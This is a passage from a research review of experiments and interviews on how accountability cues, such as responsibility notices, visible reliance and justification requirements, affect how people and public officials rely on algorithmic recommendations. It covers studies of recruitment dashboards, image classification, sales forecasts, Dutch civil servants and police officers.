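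Participants who expected the interview lent the agent 13.9 staff on average, compared with 9.25 in the other group. As a result, the agent's hospital treated more patients (57.95 rather than 53.2), but the participants' own hospitals treated fewer (79.6 rather than 82.6). Accountability therefore changed how participants shared their staff, but the total number of patients treated across the two hospitals did not differ significantly between the groups.

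It isn't clear that expecting an interview worked by making participants feel more accountable. Those who expected one rated themselves slightly less prepared to justify their decisions than those who didn't (5.55 versus 5.95 out of 7), but the difference was not significant. The groups' ratings of effort and mental demand did not differ significantly either.

Wilkins's experiment is weak evidence about reliance on recommendations, because the agent gave no advice that participants could wrongly follow. The comparison is also more extreme than the one an agency faces, because Wilkins's second group believed that nobody would ever know how they had played, while officials who see no accountability cue still know that their computer records what they do.

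### From students to serving officials

Experiments with students can show that an accountability cue is able to change how people use an automated aid. They are less useful for predicting how much it will change a caseworker's decisions, partly because students have so little to lose. A student who performs badly still receives her course credit, while a caseworker may face a complaint or a disciplinary hearing. A cue could therefore affect officials more than students, or it could affect them less if they already feel accountable or have seen many earlier warnings that had no consequences.

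Participants in these experiments also answer to a different audience than public officials do. In the experiment on political opinions by Tetlock and colleagues, people who knew their audience's views tended to adopt them. A student who has just heard that an aid is fallible but the gauges are perfect can easily guess that the experimenter wants her to check the gauges, and she may do so to please him. A caseworker's manager may want the queue cleared by Friday, and being accountable to him could make the caseworker check less.

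Experience might protect officials from automation bias, but *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses mixed evidence from fields such as radiology and aviation. An experienced caseworker may recognise an odd score more quickly than a student would, or she may have accepted so many good scores that she no longer checks them.

The students in the simulator and the caseworker probably differ most in how much effort checking takes. A student could find the truth by glancing at a gauge, while the caseworker needs twenty minutes with the bank statements and may still be unsure. If accountability works by making people check, it should work more easily in the simulator. On the other hand, the students had to keep steering while they watched for events, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, links complacency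 to situations in which manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention. An official with time to consider one claim might therefore respond better to a cue than a student who is also steering, though an official busy with other claims and phone calls might not.

These results are early, and few studies have followed up the accountability findings. In 2019, Wilkins found only two earlier studies of accountability in people's use of automation, the 2000 flight experiment and the one by Shah and Bliss. This count leaves out the work from the 1990s, including the study in which the imposed demands made no significant difference for pilots. It is unclear whether anyone has replicated the flight experiments since 2020. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) examines a written responsibility notice in personnel selection, which is much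 closer to office work.

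## Experiments with responsibility notices and visible reliance in office tasks

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer and colleagues tested whether a written notice would make people look beyond a tool's scores when shortlisting job applicants. This task is much like a caseworker's, since the recruiter sees a score first and finds out whether it is sound only by opening the file.

### A responsibility notice in personnel selection

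Participants sat in a university computer room and imagined that they were HR professionals filling two posts, head of a marketing department and branch manager of a psychosocial facility. For each post, they had up to ten minutes to choose and rank the best five of ten applicants. A dashboard listed all ten with ratings of their suitability. Clicking on an applicant opened a profile, and from there participants could open more detailed pages and a transcript of the applicant's conversation with a chatbot.

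The researchers planted three errors in each list. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only in the profiles, so anyone who chose from the first screen would miss them.

The experiment crossed three versions of the printed instructions with two versions of the dashboard. The control group read only how the dashboard worked. The second version added that errors might occur, because similar systems had made them, and that it was therefore essential to check all the relevant information. The third added a responsibility notice, in which participants read that the dashboard did not make the final decision, that European data protection law gives applicants a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions, and that they were obliged to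 verify the dashboard's assessment. They also read "You are responsible for the selection decision" and that they would be asked about their reasoning afterwards. The notice therefore combined a statement of responsibility with a justification requirement, though the researchers never made anyone justify a choice.

As for the dashboard, half the participants saw one percentage score per applicant and half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

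The analysis covered 93 people with an average age of 23. Nine in ten were full-time students, mostly of psychology, and only ten participants had any experience in human resources. Software recorded the time, clicks and pages at each level of the dashboard. The table shows some of the averages.

| | Control | Error warning | Responsibility notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages visited, first post | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
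| Detail pages visited, second post | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Seconds on chatbot transcripts, second post | 15.2 | 32.2 | 17.8 |
| Right applicants chosen, first post (of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen, second post (of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of decision quality (of 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

Participants who read the error warning visited significantly more detail pages for the first post and spent significantly longer on the transcripts for the second. Those who read the responsibility notice did not differ significantly from the control group on any measure of checking. The type of rating made little difference. People who saw a single percentage left the first screen sooner, but they checked about as much elsewhere and chose equally well.

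Neither text significantly changed how many right applicants people chose. The task was easy, with every group averaging more than four out of five, so there was little room to improve. People who visited more detail pages tended to make more right choices, with a correlation of 0.49 for the first post and 0.34 for the second, but careful people may both check more and choose better for other reasons. The error warning caused people to check more, but they chose no better than the control group, even though they thought they had.

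Where participants looked may partly explain this. For the second post, the significant increases were all in the chatbot transcripts, which contained answers to a personality questionnaire and could not reveal a missing qualification. An agency that counted opened pages would have recorded these increases as an improvement.

The count of right applicants also combines two kinds of error. A participant could lose a point by choosing someone the dashboard had overrated or by passing over someone it had rated correctly. If a notice reduced one error and increased the other by the same amount, the total would not change.

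### Why the notice may have had no effect

The simplest explanation is that the experiment was too small. Kupfer and colleagues planned to detect differences of 0.4 standard deviations, but with 28 people in the control group and 32 in the responsibility group, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.7 standard deviations or larger. That is roughly seven more detail pages than the eight the control group visited. For the first post, the 95% confidence interval for the notice's effect ran from 3.9 fewer pages to 8.2 more, so the notice could have nearly halved this kind of checking or doubled it.

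The group sizes also make it risky to conclude that error warnings work better than responsibility notices. Warned participants visited 4.7 more detail pages for the first post than those who read the responsibility notice. Judging by the published averages and standard deviations, this gap is about 1.8 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The researchers also measured checking in nine ways for each post, and the warning significantly raised one measure for the first post and three for the second.

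A second possibility is that participants saw no real audience behind the notice. It said there would be questions, so they had some reason to expect that somebody would want an explanation. But they didn't know who would ask, what would count as a good answer, or what would happen if they gave a bad one. The notice therefore provided at most a partial forum in Bovens's sense.

Afterwards, participants who had read the responsibility notice agreed more strongly than the control group that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under data protection law. Their agreement averaged 3.50 out of 5, compared with 2.64 in the control group, a significant difference. However, the logs show no clear sign that they had checked it more. The statement is also a poor measure of felt accountability, because the control group had read nothing about data protection law, which may have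 lowered their agreement. Still, the result suggests that an agency should not rely only on asking its staff whether a notice made them more careful.

Kupfer and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the notice created outcome rather than process accountability, because it made participants responsible for "the selection decision". This explanation fits only partly, since the questions they were told to expect were about their reasoning. The second is that people in an experiment expect to be judged whatever their instructions, so the control group may have felt responsible too. A caseworker who knows that her manager can open any of her files is in a similar position.

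The error warning may also have given people a better reason to check. Both texts called for verification, but only the warning gave participants grounds to expect errors. In the simple model of blame and effort, the warning raised *q*, the estimated chance that a recommendation is wrong. The notice could work only by raising the expected blame, which stayed close to zero because participants had nothing at stake. Similarly, an order to check the aid had less effect on Skitka's flight crews than an explanation of how the aid leads people into errors.

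### When an evaluator can see who follows the tool

Participants in the recruitment task had no job to lose. To create something closer to a career incentive, Almog (2025, *Barriers to AI Adoption*) hired 450 US-based freelancers in July 2025 through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. All had done data annotation or similar work before. They earned $10 for about half an hour, and 30% of them would return for a second job at double the pay. An HR specialist, also hired on Upwork, would review their results and guide the choice of who returned.

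Each worker had to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. After classifying each image, she saw the recommendation of an AI model that she knew was right 85% of the time. If it differed from her answer, she could keep her own or switch to the model's, but could not choose a third category.

Almog randomly varied what the evaluator would see, and told the workers. In the private condition, the evaluator saw only each worker's final accuracy. In two public conditions, the evaluator also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. All workers knew that the evaluator had been told to look for whoever would be most accurate at the same AI-assisted task. They therefore answered to the same person for the same result, and the conditions differed only in whether the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI.

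Workers in the private condition switched to the AI's answer on 30.5% of images. When the evaluator could see their switching, the rate fell by 4.3 percentage points, or 14%. Final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, and the share of workers who did better than the AI alone fell from 24.7% to 18.5%. Both main effects were significant at the 1% level in the analysis of 449 workers, which excluded one who withdrew their data.

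Visibility mostly increased under-reliance errors. Workers in the private condition were already rejecting too many recommendations, since accepting all of them would have raised their accuracy to 85%. Almog does not report under-reliance and over-reliance errors separately, but the averages allow rough bounds. Per 100 images, visibility led to about 4.3 fewer switches and 2.7 fewer right answers. A missed switch loses a right answer only if the AI was right. If first answers were equally good in all conditions, and visibility never made workers more willing to abandon a right answer, then at least 2.7 of the 4.3 missed switches were rejections of correct recommendations, and at most 1.6 were rejections of wrong ones.

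Workers in the public conditions had not become better at telling good recommendations from bad, and their extra overrides did about as well as random ones. When Almog randomly reversed 14% of the switches in the private group's results, the average gain from seeing the AI's advice fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost exactly the 20.3 points that workers in the public conditions gained.

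Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible tried a little harder. They took about two seconds (10%) longer over their first answers, though this increase was only marginally significant and the answers were no more accurate. Looking longer at a blurred image does not make it clearer, and workers had no file to consult, so a cue that applied equally to following and overriding the AI should have left overrides roughly unchanged. Instead overrides rose, as one would expect if workers thought following the AI had a downside of its own.

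### What the workers were afraid of

Almog attributes the effect to image concerns, meaning worries about how one looks to other people. In one of several tests of this explanation, workers chose after the task whether the employer's public feedback on Upwork would praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. In the private group, 11.9% chose confidence, compared with 25.8% of the other workers. Almog concludes that workers feared looking unsure of themselves.

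The instructions complicate this comparison. Workers in the public conditions learned that their feedback would also state whether they had relied on the AI more than average. Before choosing a statement, they read that heavy reliance might worry future employers and that the statement could help with this. Their choice is therefore better evidence of what they thought heavy reliance signals than of whether they would have worried about it unprompted.

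More persuasive evidence comes from workers who returned for the second job. Almog asked 93 of them to take the evaluator's place and score 20 real profiles from 0 to 100. They could earn more if the people they scored highly went on to give more correct answers. One extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about 1 point, while one extra percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36 points. Accepting three more recommendations therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than giving one more wrong answer did.

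In Almog's formal model, a worker wants the highest possible score from the evaluator. Let *p* be her confidence in her own answer and *κ* the probability that the AI is right. If the evaluator sees only accuracy, she should switch to the AI's answer whenever *p* is at most *κ*. If the evaluator also deducts a penalty *λ*, in units of accuracy, for relying on the AI, she should switch only when *p* is at most *κ* − *λ*. With *κ* at 0.85 and *λ* at 0.36, the limit falls to 0.49. She would then keep an answer she thought had about a 50% chance of being right, even though the AI's recommendation had an 85% chance.

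Evaluators may have reasons other than prejudice to penalize switching. If two workers have the same final accuracy, the one who switched less probably got more images right unaided, which an evaluator might reasonably take as a sign of skill. Workers face the same pressure whatever the evaluator's motive.

The effect was also hard to remove. Workers in one of the public conditions learned that the evaluator had been assured of their good record on the platform. They behaved just like workers without this assurance. Some later explained that the assurance had raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

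To discourage rubber-stamping, some agencies might want to show managers how often each caseworker agrees with the fraud score. Almog's results are a reason for caution, particularly where the tool is more accurate than the staff, as it was in the experiment, where no worker alone matched the AI's accuracy. A caseworker with bank statements, however, may know things that the score leaves out, in which case some of her additional overrides would be correct. She also has colleagues and a manager who know her work, whereas the freelancers had a single evaluator they never met.

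### Advisers who can take the blame

An official may also follow a recommendation because it gives her someone else to blame. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2023), in *Managerial advice-taking*, tested this on managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland who had their own budgets and staff. Each manager played the head of a business unit that made walking aids, and had to predict next year's sales. An adviser supplied a forecast, which the manager could adjust. Half the managers read that the adviser was a human marketing expert, and half that it was an AI.

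The researchers deliberately produced a bad forecast by using a method unsuited to growing sales. If a manager's final figure missed by more than 10%, the board would question their competence and demand a written justification of at least 200 characters. Some managers could avoid writing the justification by leaving the adviser's forecast unchanged, however wrong it proved. The researchers call the adviser in this condition "blamable".

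| Adviser | Average adjustment, no exemption | Average adjustment, with exemption | Average forecast error, no exemption | Average forecast error, with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 5.05% | 2.76% | 16.98% | 18.40% |
| AI | 5.18% | 5.99% | 16.96% | 16.97% |

Managers stayed closer to the human expert's bad forecast when doing so exempted them from giving a justification, and their errors grew slightly. The exemption did not keep them closer to the AI's forecast, but they felt less responsible for the result with either adviser when they had it. Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers expect their superiors to accept a human scapegoat more readily than an algorithm. Managers who felt more at ease dealing with an AI adjusted its forecasts less under the exemption, which the researchers take to mean that a more sociable system makes a better scapegoat.

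The exemption resembles a rule at a benefits agency that officials must give reasons only when they override a recommendation. Managers with a human adviser behaved as the model of the override decision predicts for such a rule, but those with an AI adviser did not. Aschauer and colleagues also cite Fildes and Goodwin's 2007 finding that forecasters adjust forecasts less often, and by less, if they have to explain each adjustment in writing. Together, these results suggest that requiring written reasons only for overrides can discourage them, but the effect may be weaker when a manager doubts that the tool will shield her from blame.

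The evidence for even this reading is weak. The difference between human and AI advisers has a *p*-value of 0.059, and the increase in forecast error with a human adviser has a one-tailed *p*-value of 0.09. The researchers started with 225 managers and kept the 143 who answered every comprehension question correctly. Of these, 87 didn't have the exemption and 56 did, including 23 with a human adviser. If the longer instructions caused more managers to fail the comprehension questions, the remaining groups may differ in more than their instructions.

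It is also uncertain whether managers were avoiding blame. They earned a median of €1.32, of which €1.25 was a fixed fee, so some may have just wanted to avoid typing. Aschauer and colleagues reply that this would have affected both advisers equally. That is a fair point, but it depends on the difference between advisers, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

### Answering to a lender

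Accountability can also make an algorithm more attractive. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked 410 online workers to imagine owning a house and estimate its value. Some needed the value to decide whether to sell, which the researchers call an operating decision. Others had to state it on a business loan application, a reporting decision that a loan officer would review.

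After a first estimate, participants received advice from a valuation algorithm or a human estate agent. The advice was always 6% below their own figure. Some also learned that 90% of the adviser's valuations were accurate. They then gave a final estimate, and the researchers calculated how far it had moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

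A weight of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it completely.

When participants knew nothing about the algorithm's accuracy, they gave its advice an average weight of 0.53 for the decision to sell and 0.72 for the loan application. An owner whose first estimate was $300,000 would receive advice of $282,000. Her final estimate would be about $290,500 if she were deciding whether to sell and about $287,000 if she were reporting to a lender.

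Aghazadeh and colleagues had not predicted this difference, and attribute it to the appeal of an objective source. In a further experiment, 101 people chose an adviser for the loan application. Among those whose goal was an accurate estimate, 63% chose the estate agent, while 54% of those whose goal was an objective estimate chose the algorithm. People who expect to be questioned may find a computer's figure easier to defend.

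Learning about the 90% accuracy rate raised the weight of the algorithm's advice to 0.65 for the decision to sell, but left it at 0.70 for the loan application. For the estate agent, the same information raised the weight in a loan application from 0.58 to 0.79. The researchers had expected this because people under scrutiny might dwell on the 10% of cases where an algorithm fails.

However, the two tasks differ in more than accountability. A loan application is a legal document, and a seller has her own reasons to hold out for a high price. Participants in the reporting task felt only slightly more pressure to justify themselves (3.82 versus 3.44 on a seven-point scale). The house also had no known correct value, so the experiment could measure reliance but not error, and a weight of 0.72 may be better or worse than 0.53.

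Aghazadeh and Almog thus found that scrutiny had opposite effects, which makes sense if people were considering how following the tool would look to others. An algorithm's valuation looks honest to a lender who suspects that applicants inflate their figures, while frequent switching looks like a lack of ability to an evaluator deciding whom to rehire. A caseworker faces both kinds of audience. An auditor looking for favouritism may be reassured by a decision that matches the score, but a manager considering her for promotion may wonder what she adds to it.

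### Effects on each kind of error

None of the four experiments reports separate rates for following wrong recommendations and rejecting right ones. The entries for Almog are the rough limits derived above. Every forecast in the managers' task was bad, so the experiment could detect only over-reliance.

| Cue | Participants | Wrong recommendations followed | Right recommendations rejected | Accuracy |
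|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility notice with announced questions (Kupfer and colleagues) | 93, mostly students | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | No significant change |
| Reliance visible to an evaluator (Almog) | 449 freelancers | Fewer, by at most 1.6 per 100 images | More, by at least 2.7 per 100 images | Down 2.7 percentage points |
| No justification needed if a human's forecast is left unchanged (Aschauer and colleagues) | 66 managers | Followed more closely | Not tested | Slightly worse, not significant |
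| No justification needed if an AI's forecast is left unchanged (Aschauer and colleagues) | 77 managers | Not followed more closely | Not tested | Unchanged |
| Reporting a value to a lender (Aghazadeh and colleagues) | 410 online workers | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

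## Studies of serving officials: how they use advice and how answerable they feel

An accountability cue can only correct errors that officials make. Skitka's student participants relied too heavily on an automated aid, but experiments with serving officials suggest that officials err differently, by following advice more readily when it agrees with what they already believe. A cue that reduces deference to machines may have no effect on this tendency.

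### Three Dutch experiments

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands in which participants judged teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. If people defer to a prediction because it comes from a computer, they should follow the algorithm's prediction more often than the expert's.

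In both experiments, participants were not significantly more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than from a human expert. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype or an existing belief. This tendency did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human advice.

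The finding on automation bias concerns only whether participants follow an algorithm more often than an expert. If 60% of participants (an invented figure) followed a prediction from either source despite contrary evidence, the comparison would show no automation bias, even though most participants had set the evidence aside. Skitka's comparison of people with and without an aid is more useful to an agency that gives a fraud score to caseworkers who used to decide alone, while the Dutch comparison is more useful to one that replaces a colleague's opinion with a score.

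Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also warn that it is too soon to dismiss automation bias in government. Pilots had worked with reliable automation for years, but many officials have only just started using algorithms. They may defer to them more once they have seen them perform well.

### The childcare benefits scandal

The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after a childcare benefits scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 25,000 people of fraud, sometimes over a mistake as small as a missing signature. The authorities ordered some to repay tens of thousands of euros, and families went bankrupt or broke apart. About 70% of the victims had a migration background.

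An algorithm helped classify claimants as high-risk, but officials did not learn which factors lay behind a classification. When claimants challenged decisions, officials said they could not give the grounds, and some reportedly justified a decision by citing the algorithm. Requiring these officials to justify their decisions would have been of limited use, because they could have described what they found in a file but not why the system had selected it.

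The civil servants in the experiment again showed no sign of trusting an algorithm more than a human expert. Unlike the participants in the second experiment, they also showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination and of biased algorithms.

That explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. They had no comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal, and the two samples differed in other ways besides timing. Civil servants may have been less selective all along, perhaps because their training covers equal treatment. Or they may have recognised the purpose of a question about a minority teacher and answered carefully, while continuing to decide real cases as before. The researchers could have tested the explanation by reminding a random half of the participants of the scandal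 before they decided, although the reminder might have added little when newspapers were covering the story so widely.

If the explanation is right, the scandal worked somewhat like a very strong accountability cue. Officials saw that parliament, the press and the public might ask about decisions like theirs. But they also learned that such tools can be badly wrong. They would not have learned that from a line of text about responsibility, so an agency can't expect such a line to have the same effect.

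### Police officers and advice that fits their experience

Police officers showed a similar preference in a task unrelated to ethnicity. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), sent an online survey to about 400 Dutch street-level officers in May 2021. The analysis covered 124 of them, who completed 294 scenarios.

Each scenario described a burglary, a stabbing or the robbery of a cash machine. The officer had to help fence off the area and could go to one of two locations on a map. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two. The researchers had already interviewed officers about which location would seem right. After a cash machine robbery, for example, officers expect the robbers to escape by fast car along a highway, so the location near the highway fits their experience. The system recommended the location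 officers would expect in some scenarios and the other location in the rest. Half the conditions also included a short explanation.

Officers rated their trust in each recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows the averages.

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation fitted officers' experience | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Recommendation went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

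Officers trusted recommendations about 0.38 points more when these fitted their experience, a significant difference. Explanations had no significant effect. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of choosing the recommended location.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought, but recommendations that went against officers' experience still averaged nearly 5 out of 7. The comparison may also be flawed, because among officers who received no explanation, those who saw a recommendation that fit their experience also reported more trust in technology generally. This gap was under 0.6 points, but the main effect was small too. The researchers reply that the recommendations may have raised or lowered officers' general trust, which is possible if officers answered that question afterwards.

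The evidence on what officers did is weaker than the evidence on what they trusted. The researchers tested whether officers trusted a recommendation more when it matched their own judgment, and whether those who trusted it more were more likely to follow it. Combined, the two estimates imply that a matching recommendation would, through trust, raise an officer's chance of following it from 50% to only about 52%. The total effect could be far larger, because officers usually go where they already wanted to go, whatever they think of the software. The survey included a group that received no recommendation, which could have shown where officers go without one, but the researchers dropped it from the analysis because it did not bear on their hypotheses. It therefore remains unclear how many officers changed their choice because of the recommendation.

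The scenarios were fictional and neither location was correct, so the experiment could not measure errors. Its results do suggest that officials would miss a tool's mistakes when these match their intuition, and would not be persuaded by its good advice when it does not. For example, a caseworker who distrusts self-employed claimants would be slow to question a high fraud score for a market trader and quick to question a low one.

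A responsibility notice could make this worse. A caseworker who reads that the decision is hers might reasonably take this as encouragement to trust her own judgement. She would then override more of the recommendations that contradict her intuition, including correct ones, and keep accepting those that confirm it. A justification requirement is more likely to help if it makes her anticipate objections, as people did in Tetlock and colleagues' experiment when they expected to face an audience whose views they didn't know. A form could include a question about the strongest evidence against her decision, whatever she decided. Nobody seems to have tested either suggestion on officials.

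### Real discussions and known answers

Survey scenarios leave out the colleagues, records and deadlines that surround a real decision. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2025) is closer to ordinary work because it analyses verbatim transcripts of discussions among caseworkers in Douglas County, in the United States. The caseworkers were deciding whether the government should intervene in a family, and a tool gave them risk scores as part of a randomised trial.

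According to Eiermann and colleagues, the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to others. McLaughlin and Spiess want designers to do roughly the same thing for users by withholding recommendations in uncertain cases. In such an office, a warning not to rely on the score would change little in mid-range cases. The caseworkers also discussed families aloud, so their colleagues could already question their reasoning. A written notice may therefore add less than it would for a caseworker working alone.

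In one experiment, caseworkers from nonprofit outreach organisations in Los Angeles answered multiple-choice questions that were difficult but realistic for their job. Experts had verified the answers, whereas child welfare cases rarely have a known correct answer. Caseworkers who worked without help got 49% right. Others saw suggestions from a chatbot whose overall accuracy the researchers varied from 53% to 100%.

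When the chatbot was right at least 96% of the time, caseworkers' accuracy rose by 27 percentage points, to about 76%. That is a large gain, but they would have scored at least 96% by accepting every suggestion. They must therefore have answered at least 20 of every 100 questions wrongly after seeing the right answer. A cue that made these caseworkers more sceptical could have prevented at most four over-reliance errors per 100 questions, and it could have led them to reject many more correct suggestions.

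These caseworkers worked for nonprofits rather than government, and they answered quiz questions with no client waiting for the result. They also received no accountability cue. But the result is a reason to measure under-reliance among officials before assuming that they rely on their tools too much.

### An experiment that randomised accountability

Busuioc and Alon-Barkat, who also ran the experiments on teachers, use the design closest to this report's question in *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, a paper for a conference of the European Consortium for Political Research. They repeat their earlier survey experiment, but randomly assign participants to either a control group or *pre-decisional accountability*, in which people learn before deciding that they may have to answer for the decision. They hypothesize that accountable participants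 will show less selective adherence.

The abstract describes the design but includes no results, and it does not specify whether the participants are officials or what they are told about their audience. No later version appears to exist as of October 2026. In 2024, the two researchers still described accountability as a possible remedy that others should test. The cue may have had no effect, since null results often go unpublished, but researchers abandon projects for many other reasons.

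The experiment would have needed a great many participants. Selective adherence is the difference between how often people follow a negative prediction about a minority teacher and how often they follow one about a majority teacher. To find out whether accountability shrinks this difference, researchers must compare it between people who get an accountability cue and people who don't. With another 1,345 participants, divided equally among the four combinations of teacher and cue, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it was about 15 percentage points or more. This assumes that about half of each group followed the prediction. If selective adherence were 10 points and the cue removed it completely, they would still miss the effect more than half the time.

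A positive result could also mean two different things. Suppose that, without the cue, participants follow 60% of negative predictions about minority teachers and 50% of those about majority teachers. The cue might lower the first figure to 50% or raise the second to 60%. Either change would eliminate selective adherence, but in the second case participants would treat the two groups equally by setting aside contrary evidence more often. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat would need to report all four rates, with and without the cue for each group, to distinguish these outcomes.

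The new experiment copies the old one, so the prediction presumably still conflicts with the other evidence every time, and participants would have no chance to reject a recommendation that the evidence supports. The experiment could show that accountable people discriminate less, which would matter a great deal for the Dutch benefits office, but not whether they also reject more good advice.

### When the tool changes how answerable officials feel

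Other researchers have asked officials how accountable they feel when a tool is involved in their decisions. In a survey experiment with a representative sample of 190 traffic police, conducted with the support of officers in Henan, China, officers felt less accountable when AI was used. AI had this effect by reducing *perceived discretion*, which is how much freedom officers believe they have in a decision. Officers who felt less free also felt less accountable.

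The traffic police experiment shows how the tool affects officers' sense of accountability, but an agency that displays a notice is interested in the reverse effect. It wants to know whether the notice makes officials feel more accountable, and whether feeling more accountable leads them to use the tool better. The experiment did not measure reliance, so an officer who felt less accountable may have checked the system's output just as carefully as before.

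The role of discretion is also less certain than the effect of AI, because researchers can randomly assign whether a scenario involves AI but not how free an officer feels. Officers who generally feel in charge of their work may also feel answerable for it, which would link the two feelings even if neither caused the other. Each officer also answered under more than one condition, so some may have noticed what had changed and guessed what the researchers expected.

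Despite these limits, the experiment bears on the possibility that cues fail because people already feel fully accountable, as the commercial pilots perhaps did. If a tool makes officials feel less accountable, a cue could restore that feeling. The result also suggests that wording alone may not be enough. A caseworker who must process forty claims a day, and whose supervisor questions every override, may read that "the decision is yours" and not believe it. To make her feel accountable, her agency might first have to give her enough time and authority to override the tool.

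A tool can also make officials more answerable. In a study of public employment offices, caseworkers received algorithmic predictions of how long job seekers would remain unemployed. They met some job seekers more often each month, apparently those predicted to be unemployed for a short time, and these job seekers left unemployment sooner without earning lower wages afterwards. The effect was largest where the caseworkers had also expected a short spell of unemployment.

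The researchers attribute this to caseworkers' concern for their reputations. Supervisors already monitored outcomes and discussed individual cases, but if a job seeker stayed unemployed, they could not easily tell whether the caseworker had made too little effort or the case was hard. A prediction that everyone can see gives supervisors a benchmark, so a caseworker has to explain why a client who was predicted to find work easily is still unemployed after six months.

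This is only one interpretation of how caseworkers behaved. They may instead have thought their time was better spent on people with good prospects. But if the interpretation is right, a prediction can itself act as an accountability cue when a supervisor also sees it. That cue may put more pressure on caseworkers in some cases than in others. Nobody will question a caseworker when a job seeker who was predicted to be unemployed for a long time stays unemployed, even if a few more meetings would have helped him.

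The two studies are compatible. The police officers felt less free to decide, while the employment caseworkers kept control of their effort and had a supervisor who could judge it better. A fraud score in a benefits office might have either effect, depending on whether the manager uses it to dictate decisions or to examine them.

### What British public servants describe

Interviews from the United Kingdom give some idea of what else, besides accountability cues, influences officials in an ordinary office. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and third-sector professionals between June and August 2025 about the use of AI in local government, particularly in services for children with special educational needs and disabilities. Most of the tools the interviewees discussed were general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's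 Copilot, which write and summarise text but do not score cases.

Participants worried that public servants trust AI output too much. One described a social worker who had used Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary said something completely different. The participant said the person concerned might have received the wrong care plan if the social worker had not read the summary. She caught the mistake, but the example shows that some tools' output is harder to check than others'. A caseworker can compare a fraud score with bank statements, but checking a summary means reading the original, which the summary was meant to save her from doing.

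Several participants thought that a person should remain responsible for important decisions, and one council's representative did not want AI involved in any decision about benefits. Participants also described a "liability mismatch", in which the person formally accountable for overseeing an AI system often lacks the authority or skill to intervene. A stronger accountability cue would increase the blame such a person expects without making errors easier to avoid.

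Participants doubted that written rules have much effect. One said that "having an AI policy doesn't necessarily change what they do in practice". Another complained that the policy was full of jargon and hard to find. These are the opinions of 17 people, whom Lyu and colleagues recruited partly through their own networks, so they can't show how common the problem is. They suggest, though, that an agency should check whether staff have read a notice before concluding that it doesn't work.

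Some council staff also use ChatGPT in secret, according to participants, one of whom estimated that the council had more than a thousand users a month. Official tools arrive slowly because institutions fear the risks, and staff use unofficial ones in the meantime. These users won't see a notice on an approved tool's screen, and an audit of that tool's log won't detect them. A threatening notice might lead more people to hide what they use. Almog's freelancers relied less on the AI when an evaluator could see when they relied on it, but they had no private AI to use instead.

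In interviews from another project, some bureaucrats felt personally accountable for the algorithms they used. Their accounts suggest that strict evaluation and auditing of a tool can make officials more willing to rely on it. An audit notice could therefore lead officials to check a tool's output more or less, depending on what is being audited. A caseworker who learns that auditors will review her decisions has a reason to check the fraud score, but if she learns that auditors have already examined the score, she may feel that somebody has done the checking for her. If the agency says only that "this process is subject to audit", she can't tell which kind of audit it means.

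### The missing trial

As of October 2026, no published or registered trial appears to have given serving officials an accountability cue while they use an algorithm and then measured their decisions. Choi, Jo and Schnell (2026) registered one of the closest studies, *Value alignment in the public sector*. They planned to survey 1,800 people in May and June 2026 about how street-level bureaucrats decide in hypothetical encounters with citizens. The survey randomly varies the organisation's management style, such as bureaucratic, innovative or participatory, and the values the AI system is said to serve.

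Choi and colleagues ask whether officials rely more on an AI system whose values match those of their managers. Their registration contains no results yet. A bureaucratic management style might make some participants feel more answerable, but the registration does not mention telling anyone that they will have to explain a decision. The outcomes include how willing participants are to use the AI, but this tells us little about whether they can tell its good recommendations from its bad ones.

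The gap exists partly because field experiments on accountability are rare in general. No field experiment had tested even the claim that accountability reduces discrimination at work until *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026). Experiments that involve officials and algorithms are also hard to arrange, because an agency must release staff from their normal work, share confidential files, and accept that the results may embarrass it.

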